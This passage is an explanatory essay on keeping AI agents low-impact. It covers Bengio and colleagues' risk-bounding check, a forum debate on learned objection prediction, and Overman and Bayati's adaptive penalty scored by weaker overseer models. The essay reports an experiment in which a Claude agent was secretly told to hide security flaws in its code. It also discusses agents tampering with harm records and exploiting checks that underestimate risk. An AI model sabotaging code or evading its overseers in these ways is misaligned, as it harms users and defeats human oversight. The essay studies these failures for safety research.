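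Bengio and colleagues tested the checks in a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever gave a random reward around an average that the agent had to learn, but any reward above a certain limit blew up the machine and ended the game. With a small k, the check rejected almost every lever, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but collected little reward. With k close to 1, the check rejected few levers and the agent often caused an explosion. With values of k in between, it did about as well as a check that used the average risk, sometimes slightly better or slightly worse, so the guaranteed bound was of little practical use in this game.

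Even with a check that used the true risks, the agent often died when the check allowed actions with up to a 10% risk of death. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns compounds to a 93% chance of death. The limit for a single action therefore has to be much lower than the overall risk that designers would accept.

In a chaotic world, the check's result depends heavily on how the theories represent chance. Suppose the check treats a million equally likely states of the atmosphere as a million separate theories, each predicting one definite course of weather. To meet the condition on k, it has to keep them all. In some of them a footstep leads to a hurricane, and in others standing still does, so the bound is 100% for both and the check rejects everything. If each theory instead treats the exact state of the air as random, the bound might be 2% for both actions. The check would then reject the footstep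 only if 2% was also too high for standing still.

Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the theories is true and that the check receives information about what counts as harm, but they leave open how to provide that information. An agent might also tamper with the records of harm. While the records are accurate, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm make the same predictions, so the check can keep both. If tampering counts as harm under the theory about actual harm, the check could reject the first attempt to tamper. If the attempt succeeds anyway, later evidence will favor the theory about recorded harm. The check also can't detect a danger that none of its theories includes, and an agent that proposes actions might learn to find ones whose risk the check underestimates.

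### Learning what people object to

Designers could also train an agent to predict which changes people would object to, without defining impact. In an online discussion of low-impact AI, one participant proposed an agent that avoids a change if it predicts that a person, when asked, would call it problematic. The agent wouldn't need a complete understanding of human values. If it could learn only to recognize big changes, and 1% of them are important, it could treat each one as having a 1% chance of being important and ask about it if necessary. The participant argued that this would be at least as safe as a separate impact measure. Machine learning has a better record than definitions written by hand, and low impact probably has no simple definition.

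Another participant replied that people can check only so much. Ten checkers who each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day can look at 440 items a day. A catastrophic change that the agent notices but ranks 1,000th will go unchecked. The same participant worried that a learned idea of what is objectionable might work on everything in the training data and then fail once a more capable agent had new options, much as a pattern of static can fool an image classifier. If people understood the core of low impact, they could better judge how an agent's idea of it would carry over to new situations. The first participant agreed that it was worth studying how a learned measure would generalize, and thought they might disagree mostly about emphasis.

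Neither position deals with an agent that doesn't foresee the change. The robot may know that people object to dead fish, but if it thinks the solvent is almost harmless, it has no reason to ask. It would do better to predict objections to actions as well as to outcomes. Someone who would object to pouring solvent down a drain may know something about drains that the robot doesn't. That leaves only harm that neither the agent nor the people who trained it would have expected.

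### Adjusting the penalty after harm occurs

The methods so far try to prevent harm before there is any evidence of it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026), by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, uses harm that has already happened to decide how cautious an agent should be. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Overman and Bayati start from the AUP penalty and replace the attainable utilities with the scores of a group of *overseers*. An overseer can be anything that gives an action a number, such as a smaller language model or a simple safety rule. In each situation, the penalty for an action a is

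R = Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(baseline)|

where q_i is overseer i's score and the baseline is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing. The agent takes the action with the highest value of U − μR, where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. The overseers don't have to agree about what is good, and nobody has to calculate what the agent could achieve if it pursued other goals.

They also avoid having to choose μ in advance. After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1, with 1 for full harm, and updates

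μ ← μ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, each harmful action raises μ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful action therefore balances 19 harmless ones, which gives a harm rate of 5%.

If μ passes some level μ*, the penalty outweighs any advantage and the agent always takes the baseline action. The baseline does no harm, so μ then starts to fall. Because μ can't rise far above μ*, harm can't stay above the target for long. After T actions, the average loss is at most

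α + ((μ* − μ₀)/η + 1) / T

where μ₀ is the starting value of μ. If μ* is 6 and μ₀ is 0, the limit is 12% after 300 actions and 5.7% after 3,000. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces. Delays in observing harm only add a term that shrinks over time.

Overman and Bayati's main test used 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the experimenters secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. The quickest solution was always honest and served as the baseline. Ten smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 models scored each solution, and each model saw only four random files from the project. The system treated more thorough solutions as more useful and recorded a loss of 1 whenever it chose a solution with a hidden flaw.

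The last column of the table is a comparison that isn't in the paper. It gives the share of problems one would expect to solve by tossing a weighted coin between the quickest and the most thorough solution, with the same rate of hidden flaws:

| Target α | Hidden flaws | Problems solved | Solved with a weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the quickest | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
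| 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 0.15 | 14.0% | 16.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of hidden flaws stayed close to the target, but mostly because of the update rule, which would hold the rate down even with poor overseers by choosing the baseline more often. The system solved only slightly more problems than the coin would, so the overseers apparently added little. In an earlier version of the test with a 5% target, the system fell back on the baseline in 66% of cases, although only about 30% contained an attempt to hide a flaw. However, the system does not need to be told in advance how often the thorough solutions are flawed, as someone using the coin would. When the experimenters raised the share of sabotaged solutions from 20% to 80% partway through,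 the rate of hidden flaws stayed at about 6% for a target of 5%. It reached 18% with a majority vote whose threshold also adapted.

Overman and Bayati also tested the system in text adventure games that involve moral choices. In one game, an unrestrained agent committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54. With a target rate of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the reward was about the same. In another game, a target of 10% cut the rate from 30% to 8.2% but reduced the reward by about a quarter. The same type of model both played the games and identified violations, so these figures would exclude any it missed.

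A small grid world provided a direct comparison with AUP. An agent had to cross land where wildlife was common in summer and rare in winter. At nearly the same overall rate of harm, the agent earned 70 points with the adjustable penalty and 62 with a fixed one. In a sample of winter behavior, it explored 36 squares with the adjustable penalty instead of 19, but it also did almost three times as much harm. A target can therefore act as an allowance, since μ keeps falling after a long period without harm and the agent becomes freer to do something harmful.

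The guarantee assumes that the baseline is always safe, that every other action receives some penalty, and that someone observes the harm. Random observation errors mostly average out, but harm that regularly goes unnoticed doesn't. If people notice only half of the harm, the system can hold the recorded rate at 5% while the real rate is 10%.

The system can respond very slowly when the overseers don't recognize a danger. Suppose they give pouring the solvent a penalty of only 0.01, and pouring is worth 1 point more than the baseline of using the collection point. The robot will keep pouring until μ reaches 100. If μ starts at 10 and η is 0.3, this will take more than 300 incidents in which fish die. Larger adjustments to μ would reach 100 sooner but would make the penalty swing widely after every incident.

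Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a limit on the long-run rate of harm is not well suited to very rare catastrophes. The system raises μ only after the harm is done, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. And because a loss can't exceed 1, flooding a town raises μ by no more than hiding one security flaw.
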